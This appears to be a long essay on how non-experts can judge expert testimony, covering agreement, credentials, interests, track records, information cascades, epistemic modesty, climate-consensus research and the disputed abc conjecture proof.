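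The example shows that a debater's manner is a poor guide, but viewers could still have learned something from what the debaters said. The specialists' claim was about elderly and ill people, while Köhler's main argument was about smokers, many of whom are neither. Viewers without training could have asked whether his reply addressed the claim.

### Agreement and credentials

The patient could ask other cardiologists which doctor is right. Goldman warns that their agreement may add no evidence, as when a guru's followers repeat whatever he believes. The same is true of a colleague who endorses only 80 percent of the surgeon's opinions, if he is as likely to endorse the wrong ones as the right ones. The likelihood ratio of his endorsement is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so it gives the patient no reason to change her mind. His agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the surgeon is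 right, for example because he ran his own tests or checked the surgeon's reasoning for errors.

Goldman thinks non-experts can often presume some independence among scientists, since scientists criticize one another. But he adds that people in the same field have often learned from the same few colleagues, so a modest majority may mean little. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't advise a non-expert to side with them, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. It is harder to say how much weight an overwhelming majority deserves.

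Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that outsiders can't tell whether experts are reasonably relying on one another or have fallen into groupthink. Every scientist relies on colleagues' results, and a biologist may accept evolution partly on trust. The appropriate amount of reliance varies by field, and only people who know a field well can tell when it is excessive. Critics of climate science take advantage of this by conceding that most scientists disagree with them and calling the agreement groupthink.

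Credentials are easier to observe than independence. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because a degree shows that the examiners thought the candidate had mastered the field's methods and accepted its basic facts. A credential therefore can't show that the field itself is sound. Credentials also reflect past achievement. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Levy adds that a long-running dispute usually has impressive credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the people who organized doubt about climate change. Dissenters can also set up institutions and prizes of their own.

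The patient can still use credentials to rule people out, since someone with no medical training probably shouldn't be advising her on surgery. But credentials won't help her choose between two cardiologists with similar qualifications.

### Who gains from the answer?

Goldman says that a non-expert with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead more than one who does. Interests can also distort an expert's judgment without his noticing. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues reviewed economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the analyses that nonprofit organizations paid for, but in only 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for.

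If the nonprofit studies were always right and the companies studied the same mix of drugs, 38 of every 100 company studies would concern drugs that deserved an unfavorable verdict, but only 5 would reach one. The other 33 would be wrongly favorable and 62 would be rightly favorable, so about a third of the companies' favorable verdicts would be wrong. A favorable verdict would be only 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it. An unfavorable verdict would be rare but nearly conclusive. The actual bias may be smaller, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising.

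Likewise, a surgeon who earns more by operating gives the patient stronger evidence when he advises against surgery than when he recommends it.

Non-experts can easily misread experts' interests. Climate skeptics point out that climate scientists also depend on grants and want prestige, and Levy thinks a non-expert can't judge which side's motives distort its work more. Sponsors can also make their influence hard to see. The tobacco industry paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, so a reader checking those papers for errors might have found none. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because its members will back one another up and an outsider will have trouble noticing it.

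### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a non-expert. Experts often choose from a huge number of possible answers, as a doctor does when she picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Track records can also be a reason to trust people who don't have one yet. If a surgeon with excellent results trains others, they will probably be good too.

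But the patient may not be able to get a track record, and a juror can't look up the witnesses' records. Grundmann adds that history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions that laypeople can check. A track record may also be evidence of the wrong skill. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work, your mechanic knows how to replace brake pads, but you haven't learned whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a surgeon's patients may all recover even if he was wrong that they needed surgery.

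Short track records also mislead. Suppose one forecaster is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each prediction is independent of the rest. After ten predictions each, the weaker forecaster will be ahead 24 percent of the time and tied 17 percent of the time. After a hundred each, the weaker one will be ahead only about 6 percent of the time.

In *Track Records*, Huang found in simulations that giving scientists perfect access to one another's records can make the group less accurate. Her simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each of 100 rounds, they toss the coin, update their beliefs with some error, and predict the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate everyone else's past predictions have been. In one version, they learn only from their own tosses. In another, they also move toward the average opinion of the people with the best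 records. Some consult only the top 5 percent of the group, and others up to half.

Consulting the best performers made the group less accurate. It also made how much others relied on a scientist a much weaker guide to her accuracy. Some scientists had good early records by luck, and the rest of the group moved toward their opinions. Once everyone believed nearly the same thing, their records were too similar to tell them apart. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, predicting 70 percent gives an average squared error of 0.21, and predicting 72 percent gives 0.2104.

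Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored one another's records until the 51st round. It improved less when half of them chose their advisers at random. Huang notes that waiting is often impractical, since experiments cost money and some questions allow few predictions. She also mentions a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult and the results are better.

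Huang's model is about scientists who advise one another, so it doesn't show that patients should ignore surgeons' results. A patient who follows the surgeon with the best long record doesn't distort anyone's research. She can still learn from the model that a profession's most admired members may owe some of their standing to early luck.

### Anderson's more hopeful view

Goldman ends his paper with cause for "neither elation nor gloom" and calls the non-expert's situation often daunting. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, thinks that anyone with a high school education and an internet connection can easily assess scientific testimony. She wants voters to be able to judge policies that rest on science, and gives them four things to check:

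- **Expertise.** She ranks people from laypeople up to leaders of a field. Their word should count for much more once they regularly publish research in the field.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked or selectively chosen data, and false accusations of dishonesty against opponents.
- **Responsibility.** Trustworthy experts share their data, submit their work to other experts for review, and respond to criticism.
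- **Consensus.** Reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by scientific academies can show whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson's test of responsibility resembles Goldman's point about rebuttals. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils, and a paleontologist responds by describing a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The first person just repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't replied. Anderson admits that he would pass the test if he said the fossils were reptiles, which is false but still a reply. So her test catches people who ignore an objection but not those who invent an answer.

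Anderson applies her checks to global warming, using little more than Wikipedia. One survey found that 97 percent of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought that human activity contributed significantly to it. Organizers of an opposing petition claimed 31,072 signers, but only 3,697 of them said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* looked at 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher among them.

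She also describes the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years that rises steeply at the end. After critics attacked the 1998 study behind it, the National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers published corrected work based on better data, and other scientists found the same pattern using different methods. Some critics ignored all this and went on alleging fraud. A reader who doesn't understand the statistics can still see who answered criticism and who didn't.

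Anderson is optimistic partly because her example is climate change, where the experts agreed overwhelmingly and volunteers had already collected the evidence in one place. The patient whose cardiologists disagree about her heart can't use an encyclopedia to find out which one is right.

Anderson thinks this conclusion is easy to reach, but she also found that many people didn't reach it. The share of Americans who believed that humans had caused global warming fell from 61 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2010. She blames this partly on misleading news coverage and partly on people's habit of trusting experts who share their values. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said that global warming was a serious risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy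 expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author said that the risk was low, the figures were 51 percent and 86 percent. The credentials were the same in both cases, so people were judging the experts by what they already believed about the climate instead of learning from them.

### Do these checks only extend trust we already have?

Levy accepts that the criteria pick out reliable experts but denies that non-experts can use them to settle a dispute. Each check raises another question that takes expertise to answer, such as whether a rebuttal is sound or whether a field's members are independent enough. A layperson who answers these questions herself is judging outside her competence, much as Pauling did with vitamin C.

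Levy says that in practice people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities trusts the professors they employ, and someone who trusts a climate-skeptic institute trusts the people it recommends. Both may check credentials and funding conscientiously, but only the one who started out trusting reliable institutions will end up with good information. Levy would therefore put less effort into advising individuals and more into making reliable sources easy to recognize.

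Grundmann partly agrees. A layperson can't use agreement among experts until she knows who the experts are, so he advises her to first trust science as an institution that selects competent people, then follow the view most scientists share. She should withdraw that trust if she learns that a field has broken its own rules, as Soviet biology did when it suppressed opponents of Trofim Lysenko's theories about heredity.

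Levy is right that most checks depend on earlier trust, but Goldman's example of predicting an eclipse is an exception. A person who distrusts every university can still see whether the sky goes dark when the astronomers said it would. If it does, she has a new reason to trust astronomers. She can't learn much about economists this way, because their predictions are harder to check.

Levy also argues that if track records could settle a persistent dispute, people would already have used them to do so. That may be true of society as a whole, but someone who has just heard of a dispute hasn't used any of the evidence yet. The viewers who were baffled by Köhler and Wichmann could have learned a lot from five minutes of checking track records.

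### Testing the five sources on ulcers

We can test the five sources on the dispute over stomach ulcers, because we now know that Marshall and Warren were right to blame a bacterium. They won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Suppose a patient with an ulcer had looked into the question in 1989, after Marshall and Warren published their trial of antibiotics.

| Source | What she could have learned | Which side it favored |
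|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Critics said the bacterium might only infect stomachs that were already damaged. In 1984 Marshall had swallowed some himself and his healthy stomach became inflamed, though he didn't get an ulcer. | Bacterium, moderately |
| Agreement | Most specialists favored acid. | Acid, strongly |
| Credentials | Marshall had been a trainee when he began the work. James Black, who developed an acid-reducing drug, had just won a Nobel Prize. | Acid, strongly |
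| Interests | Companies earned fortunes from acid-reducing drugs, which many patients took for years. | Bacterium, weakly |
| Track record | Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back. In the 1988 trial, they returned within a year in 84 percent of patients who still had the bacterium and 21 percent of those who had got rid of it. | Bacterium, strongly |

Expert agreement and credentials favored the acid theory, which was wrong about what causes ulcers. The relapse rate was the most useful evidence because it tested that question. The acid theory had a good record on healing ulcers, as Levy's mechanic does on replacing brake pads, but that record didn't show what had caused the ulcers. A patient can also notice whether her own ulcer comes back, though she would need the trial to know how often this happens to others.

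This dispute is famous because the outsiders were right, so it is a poor guide to other disputes. In the dispute over vitamin C, Pauling's two Nobel Prizes were misleading, and the medical researchers who agreed with one another were right. Pauling's accusations of fraud, one of Anderson's warning signs, also correctly counted against him. In both disputes, trials of the disputed claim gave the right answer. A non-expert who can't evaluate a trial can still ask each side what result would prove it wrong, and whether anyone has looked for it.

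### When is it right to suspend judgment?

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus and then to accept it. Levy's view of honest disputes supports suspending judgment in the meantime, since a non-expert can hardly expect to settle a question on which specialists disagree.

Suspending judgment is a sensible default for belief, but it doesn't mean giving each side a 50 percent chance. If the patient's two cardiologists are equally reliable and equally likely to err in either direction, their opinions cancel out, and she should be as confident that surgery will help as she was before she heard them. If surgery helps only one in ten people with her condition, she should still think it probably won't help her.

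A non-expert who suspends judgment may still have to decide what to do. The ulcer patient of 1989 would have had to take something, and staying on acid-reducing drugs alone was a choice too. Suppose she gave the bacterial theory only a 30 percent chance of being right, and counted a lasting cure as a gain of 10 and the trouble and side effects of antibiotics as a loss of 1. Taking the antibiotics would then bring an average gain of 3 for a loss of 1. Like the warden, she could act without believing, and she could keep taking the acid-reducing drugs as well. Surgery is different because it can't be undone. If waiting is safe, the heart patient could try the tablets first and still have the operation later.

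Anderson's rule also gives anyone who wants to delay action on a danger an incentive to make settled questions look open, because the public will suspend judgment as long as it thinks the experts disagree. Anderson reports that nearly 60 percent of climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether climate change was happening or what caused it, compared with 9 percent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. People who read "balanced" reports were less likely to believe in global warming, apparently because the reports made them think scientists were divided. Before suspending judgment, a reader should therefore check that the disagreement is among people who work on the question, not only among talk show guests.

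## Should you adopt the majority view of the experts?

A reader who has found the people who work on a question can count how many are on each side. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and each expert is right 80 percent of the time. Each opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. If the experts are independent, their ratios multiply. When two say yes and one says no, the odds are 4 × 4 × 1/4, or 4 to 1 for yes. When ten say yes and one says no, the odds are 4 to the ninth power, or about 262,000 to 1.

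If experts are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, each dissenter cancels one supporter. Only the margin matters, so eleven against ten gives the same 4 to 1 odds as two against one. A vote of 60 to 40 would then give odds of about a trillion to 1, but nobody should be that sure of something 40 percent of the experts deny. A hundred such experts would split that evenly on fewer than one question in 100,000. A close vote therefore suggests that the question is unusually hard for them or that they are not independent.

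The result changes if experts copy one another. If nine of ten experts copied their answer from the tenth, the ten count as one opinion, and the odds fall back to even when an eleventh disagrees. If three independent experts opposed those ten, the odds would be 16 to 1 that the majority was wrong.

### Does a follower's agreement count?

Goldman's warning about gurus rests on the general principle that a follower who would agree with anything the leader said adds no evidence beyond the leader's own opinion. He compares this to a rumor, which is no more credible the fourth time you hear it if everyone who told you got it from the same person.

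A follower who checks the leader's work adds some evidence, but less than an independent expert would. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student called Chad who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam but corrects half of her mistakes. Suppose Beth is right 80 percent of the time and Chad never changes a correct answer. He always agrees with her when she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. If a student as good as Beth solved the problem alone and agreed with her, the odds would rise to 16 to 1.

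David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote about testimony) thinks Goldman's general principle is false. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, explains Coady's example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecaster's predictions may know nothing about the weather but be good judges of forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that the forecaster is good.

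Suppose a man predicts a freeze tonight, and a listener thinks he is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 80 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If she had thought the chance of a freeze was 50 percent, she should now think it is 65 percent. Then she learns that a neighbor relies on him. If the neighbor would rely on 90 percent of good forecasters but only 30 percent of guessers, the chance that the man is a good forecaster rises to 75 percent, and her confidence in a freeze should rise to 72.5 percent.

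Coady is right that such followers count, but they can add only so much, as with any single source's testimony. A million careful neighbors could at most convince the listener that the forecaster is good, which would make her 80 percent confident of a freeze. A second good forecaster who independently predicted a freeze would raise her confidence to 94 percent.

Barnett's own rule explains both sides of this dispute. An agreeing opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you already had. A blind follower's agreement is predictable, so it adds nothing. The neighbor's agreement adds something only if the listener didn't already know that the neighbor trusted the forecaster.

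The rule also covers people who have never influenced one another. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the others say it is male, an onlooker should be undecided, because everyone who uses the strut had to give the same answer. Likewise, ten laboratories that rely on the same faulty instrument may all get the same wrong result without copying anyone.

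### What can a non-expert find out about independence?

Levy argues that an outsider can seldom measure how much experts in a field depend on one another, but she can ask where a particular opinion came from. Sandman (2017), who writes about communicating risk, says that most expert opinions are second-hand, because many experts haven't read the key studies and rely on what colleagues say about them. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen his scans and knows only that a competent colleague made the diagnosis. If the patient later talks to that colleague, he may think he has two opinions when he has one. He could find out by asking Matilda whether she looked at the scans.

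It also helps to ask whether people would lose anything by repeating a mistake. Coady argues that rumors usually become more credible as they spread, because people tend to drop the implausible ones. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, replies that this is true only in certain settings. Workplace rumors tend to be accurate, and become more so as they circulate, because employees care whether they are true, some colleagues have relevant information, and everyone remembers who was wrong last time. But in medieval Europe, the false story that Jews murdered Christian children spread because it fit what people already believed about Jews.

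Alexandra does accept Coady's argument that climate scientists' agreement would be evidence even if most of them relied on a few colleagues, because they are good at judging one another's competence. But by the forecaster arithmetic, that agreement would add little to those few colleagues' own evidence. Agreement is much stronger evidence if separate groups used different methods, as they did when they checked the hockey stick graph.

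People may not make these distinctions unprompted. According to *Social influence and informational independence*, participants in one recent experiment gave less weight to opinions that weren't independent, while participants in another ignored the difference.

### How imitation produces a false consensus

A group can reach a poorly supported consensus even if each member reasons well. Suppose specialists announce their answers to a yes-or-no question one at a time. Each has privately run a test that is right 80 percent of the time. Each hears the earlier answers but not the others' test results, and follows her own test when the evidence is evenly balanced.

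The first two specialists say yes. The third gets a no from her test, but with two results for yes and one for no, the odds still favor yes by 4 to 1, so she says yes. The fourth realizes that she would have said yes whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says yes whatever his own test shows, and so does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade.

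A hundred specialists could all agree in this way based on only two tests. The odds in favor of their answer would be 16 to 1, so about one such consensus in 17 would be wrong. If all hundred had published their test results, the majority would almost never be wrong. The consensus would also be easy to overturn, because three published results against it would make the opposite answer four times as likely as theirs.

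The third specialist gives the best answer she can, but she withholds information that later specialists need. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, propose thinking of cascades as a case of cooperation in the pursuit of knowledge. The specialist could cooperate, without making her own answer less accurate, by announcing her test result as well as her conclusion. A non-expert should therefore look for published results as well as endorsements.

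### Should expert opinion replace your own reasons?

A non-expert who has good grounds to trust the experts could let their opinion replace her own reasons or weigh it alongside those reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends replacement and compares it to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority is right more often than I am and I sometimes overrule it, then in those cases I will make mistakes at my usual rate instead of its lower one. She also compares people with rats. When a light flashes green 75 percent of the time, rats always predict green and are right 75 percent of the time. People predict green on about 75 percent of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5 percent of the time.

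Lackey replies that someone can do as well as the rats without setting aside her other reasons, as long as she gives the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them every time. She could do better still by following the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful. Lackey imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, whom she regards as a moral authority, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else she knows on the subject, she has nothing left to show her that the claim is outrageous. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour could stop regarding him as an authority, but Lackey points out that to do so the patient has to weigh his advice against her other beliefs. The replacement view also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree.

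Lackey's objections succeed against the principle, but Raz's warning still applies to people who overrate themselves. Suppose a patient's medical guesses are right 55 percent of the time and her doctor is right 90 percent of the time. If she weighs their opinions correctly, the odds favor the doctor by about 7 to 1 whenever they disagree, so weighing and deferring lead to the same answer. If she wrongly thinks she is right 95 percent of the time, she will always overrule him. She is most justified in overruling him when her evidence is better than his, for example when she knows she is allergic to a drug he has prescribed.

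Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisors, much as jurors treat expert witnesses. She thinks this also helps when experts disagree, because we can tell who explains the issues more clearly even if we can't tell who is right. This helps us choose a helpful advisor, but not necessarily an accurate one. For example, Köhler spoke much more clearly than Wichmann on German television.

### When equals disagree

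Experts also have to decide how much weight to give one another. Suppose two bookkeepers, each right 95 percent of the time, add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Philosophers call such equally reliable people epistemic peers. At least one bookkeeper is wrong, and each is equally likely to be, so each one's confidence in her own total should fall from 95 percent to about 49 percent. The remaining probability is that the other total is right or that both are wrong.

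In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends a version of this conciliatory answer that he calls the equal weight view. He argues that denying it leads to absurdity. If the first bookkeeper could side with herself whenever the two disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she could conclude that she was the better bookkeeper, even though nobody had checked any of the totals.

On the rival steadfast view, a bookkeeper who added the figures correctly doesn't have to lower her confidence when a colleague gets a different total, because the figures support her own. They do, but the colleague thinks they support hers too, and neither can tell from her own certainty who is right. Holding firm is easier to defend when there is separate evidence that the other person made a mistake, such as a total of 9,000 dollars for two lunches.

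A non-expert can largely avoid this dispute because she has no answer of her own. As Barnett points out, people on either side can accept that opinions are evidence for someone who has nothing else to go on.

### Should you always be modest?

The former doctor Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, applies the same reasoning to almost everything. He argues that your own impression that a claim is true should count no more than someone else's, and that your confidence should match what an idealized consensus of experts would imply, whatever your own convictions. In a 2018 discussion, Lewis and Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued about whether anyone can follow this advice.

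In his best argument, Lewis asks you to imagine your own opinion coming from a stranger. Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, intelligence agencies said the country had chemical weapons. If a stranger told you he had searched the internet for two hours and concluded it had none, you would hardly change your mind. Lewis says you should give your own two hours of searching no more weight than the stranger's.

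Habryka replies that he knows of no large group of experts who reliably get such questions right, so the stranger deserves some credence, perhaps 20 or 30 percent. He contrasts the stranger with a friend of Lewis's friend who claimed to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians have proved that their standard axioms can't settle it, so both men would dismiss that claim at once. In the end, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical weapons in Iraq. That one result shows that the agencies deserved less deference than mathematicians, though it doesn't show that strangers with search engines are reliable.

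Habryka also asks who the experts are. Most theologians and philosophers of religion believe in God, but most philosophers don't. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting world events, have often beaten specialists despite having little specialist knowledge. Lewis answers that a modest person should follow whoever has the better record, whatever their status, but he admits that anyone can adjust the list of experts until it gives the answer they wanted.

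Modesty can also produce cascades. *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrates this with three people. Adam's credence in a claim is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, so she moves to 0.6. Charlie also starts at 0.4. If he averages his own credence with the ones that Adam and Beatrice now report, he gets 0.6, but the average of the three original credences is 0.53. His result is too high because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes Adam's view, which therefore gets one and a half times the weight it should. People can avoid this by reporting their first impressions separately from the conclusions they reach after hearing others.

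A reader commenting on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a shorter version of the essay, asks what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject modesty. Following her rule would then require her to give it up. This is a serious problem for the strong version of Lewis's view, but not for the stranger test as a rule of thumb. Before trusting her own impression, a non-expert can ask how much it would sway her if it came from a stranger with the same training who had spent as many hours on the question.

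### What happens when people learn of a consensus?

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) assigned 10,527 people, recruited online, to one of three groups. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group read that too, and that 88 percent of the climate experts in a survey considered climate change a crisis. A comparison group read neither message.

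Beforehand, participants guessed on average that about 85 percent of scientists agreed, and 72 percent of participants guessed too low. The table compares people who read only the 97 percent message with the comparison group. Differences are in standard deviations, so 0.47 means the average reader of the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97 percent message |
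|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message corrected people's estimates of the consensus but barely changed their own beliefs, and the researchers found weak evidence that it had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the 88 percent figure made no further difference to beliefs, worry or support. The message didn't backfire among right-leaning participants or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups changed their estimates more than other participants, apparently because their initial estimates were lower.

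The small change in belief may be partly rational. Someone who thinks 85 percent of climate scientists agree already has most of the evidence a headcount can provide, so learning that the figure is 97 percent shouldn't change her mind much. But the results would look similar if people didn't treat the consensus as a reason to believe. The sample was also unrepresentative. About two-thirds of participants had university degrees and a third were students, so many probably accepted climate change already. People who read the message repeatedly, or who start out more doubtful, might respond differently.

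### When may a non-expert dissent?

A non-expert should normally accept a strong consensus among people who work on the question, but she sometimes has reason to doubt it. She may know something they don't, as when a patient knows she has an allergy. The experts may also be speaking outside their field. Sandman notes that technical experts deserve no special credibility on values and policy. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but they aren't trained to weigh those infections against lost lessons.

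She may also learn that the experts would have agreed even if the claim were false, for example because the government punished dissenters, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. She needs evidence about this particular consensus, such as proof that all the supporting studies used the same faulty data. That scientists sometimes succumb to groupthink isn't enough, since this is true of every field, including those whose conclusions she accepts.

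Finally, another group may have a better record on the same kind of question, as superforecasters sometimes do. A clever argument she can't find a flaw in gives her much weaker grounds for disagreeing with the majority, for the reasons that applied to the music teacher and the paper on psychic powers.

Discrediting a consensus doesn't make the opposite view true. If a non-expert learns that ten experts copied one another, and she knows of no opponents, she still has one expert's opinion, which favors the claim 4 to 1 if that expert is right 80 percent of the time. If she learns that the government would have forced them to agree whether or not the claim was true, their agreement is no evidence for it, and she should return to the confidence she had before she heard of it.

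## What should an outsider conclude about the disputed proof of the abc conjecture?

Since 2018, leading number theorists have disagreed about a single step in a claimed proof of the abc conjecture by Shinichi Mochizuki, a professor at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS). Trials can't show who is right about a mathematical proof the way they eventually did for ulcers and vitamin C.

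The conjecture is about sums of two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 5 + 16 = 21. For each sum, let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers, counting each prime once. Here *d* is 5 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 210, much larger than the total, 21, and most sums behave this way. But for 1 + 80 = 81, *d* is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and the total is about 30 to the power 1.29. According to the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, even 1.0001, only finitely many sums have a total larger than *d* raised to that exponent.

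Number theorists care about the abc conjecture because many other results would follow from it. Suppose *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*, where *n* is at least 4 and *x*, *y* and *z* are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The only primes involved are those that divide *x*, *y* or *z*, so *d* is less than *z*³, and *zⁿ* is larger than *d* to the power 4/3. The conjecture therefore allows only finitely many solutions for all such *n* together. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that there are none, using very different and much longer arguments.

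Nobody can test the conjecture the way they could test a predicted eclipse. It allows a finite number of exceptions, so finding one more wouldn't refute it.

### From the papers to the journal

In August 2012, Mochizuki posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In the last, he claims to prove the abc conjecture. Most specialists couldn't follow the papers. That November, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that proof is a social construct, and that a mathematician who convinces only himself has not proved anything. She held that Mochizuki had to convince other mathematicians, and that they had no duty to try to understand him. She is right about that, but an argument can be correct before anyone else accepts it, so other people's failure to understand it is evidence that it is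 wrong, not proof.

The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that many specialists who were new to the theory worked on it together at a 2015 workshop in Oxford. He found the workshop enlightening, but it led to no breakthrough.

In March 2018, the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the theory with Mochizuki. Scholze won the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, later that year. Stix specializes in anabelian geometry, the field from which the theory grew. In May they wrote a short report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, saying that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki published a long report and a list of comments in July, and neither side persuaded the other.

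The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that RIMS itself edits. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although other editors handled his papers.

### May the two copies be treated as one?

Mochizuki's basic idea involves matching each number in one copy of a number system with its *N*th power in a second copy. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. With *N* = 2, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is still true, but 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 9 = 25, which is false.

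The "height" of a number is roughly how many digits it has, and raising a number to the *N*th power multiplies its height by *N*. Mochizuki (2026) says in *On the Formalization of IUT* that his theory puts both copies into a common container, where he can compare them. The comparison is supposed to show that a certain height *h* of a curve stays the same when multiplied by *N*, apart from a small error *e*. Then *N* × *h* is at most *h* + *e*, so *h* is at most *e*/(*N* − 1). If *N* is 10 and *e* is 18, *h* can't exceed 2. Proving the abc conjecture requires a limit on such heights, and Corollary 3.12 makes the comparison that provides it.

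Scholze and Stix simplified the theory by treating copies of the same object as one object. They argued that comparing heights on the two sides requires a consistent way of matching their units, and that such a matching removes the gain from *N*. In the example, the error would have to be as large as (*N* − 1) × *h*. The inequality would then reduce to *N* × *h* being at most *N* × *h*, which is true of every height and so doesn't limit *h*.

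Mochizuki (2018) objects that Scholze and Stix changed the theory. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, he says that his proof never matches the two sides in the way they describe, because it measures both inside the common container. He adds that their report never discusses Theorem 3.11, which provides this container. He also says that anyone can produce a contradiction by confusing objects that an argument needs to keep apart.

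Suppose a company records one debt as 15,000 in its Tokyo ledger and as 100 in its New York ledger. Anyone who erases the currency symbols can "prove" that 15,000 equals 100, and Mochizuki says that Scholze and Stix did something like this. They reply, in effect, that restoring the symbols doesn't help, because he then needs an exchange rate to compare the ledgers, and the surprising result disappears once he uses one. He answers that he never exchanges anything, because he values both debts in gold. They disagree about whether using gold really lets him compare the debts without an exchange rate.

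Mochizuki is right that a flaw in a simplified version isn't automatically a flaw in the original. Scholze and Stix wrote that they were certain the problem would remain with every subtlety restored, but being certain doesn't prove it. Still, they don't have to prove that the theory contradicts itself, because if Corollary 3.12 doesn't follow from what Mochizuki wrote, he has no proof, even if the theory is consistent.

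### A third position

By 2025 Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona (not the philosopher who wrote about the duty to listen), had concluded that Scholze and Stix were mistaken in their criticism and that Mochizuki's proof was incomplete. He agrees with Mochizuki that the copies can really differ, and says he has constructed the spaces in which they do. Joshi (2023), in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller spaces II*, offers a proof of a limited version of Corollary 3.12. Joshi (2024), in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III*, offers a proof of the corollary itself, with a "Rosetta Stone" for reading his papers alongside Mochizuki's.

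Kirti Joshi's view is useful evidence because he has spent years on a theory much like Mochizuki's and would gain if Mochizuki were right. His judgment that the original proof is incomplete therefore counts for more than the same judgment from a skeptic. His own proof needs separate support, and Mochizuki has rejected it.

### Did both sides do what they owed?

Mochizuki asks other mathematicians to accept a theorem, and Scholze and Stix, who are clearly competent, identified a step that, if wrong, would invalidate his proof. He therefore owed them a reply. He gave one in 18 numbered comments and a longer report, and did far more to answer them than Searle did to answer Cohen.

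However, much of Mochizuki's reply amounts to telling critics that they haven't understood the theory. Scholze and Stix wrote that, during their week in Kyoto, he couldn't explain why their simplifications weren't allowed. He says he tried many times, and he denies agreeing that they understood the substance of the theory. An outsider can't determine what happened in those meetings, but can ask whether Mochizuki has since written an explanation that a capable stranger can follow.

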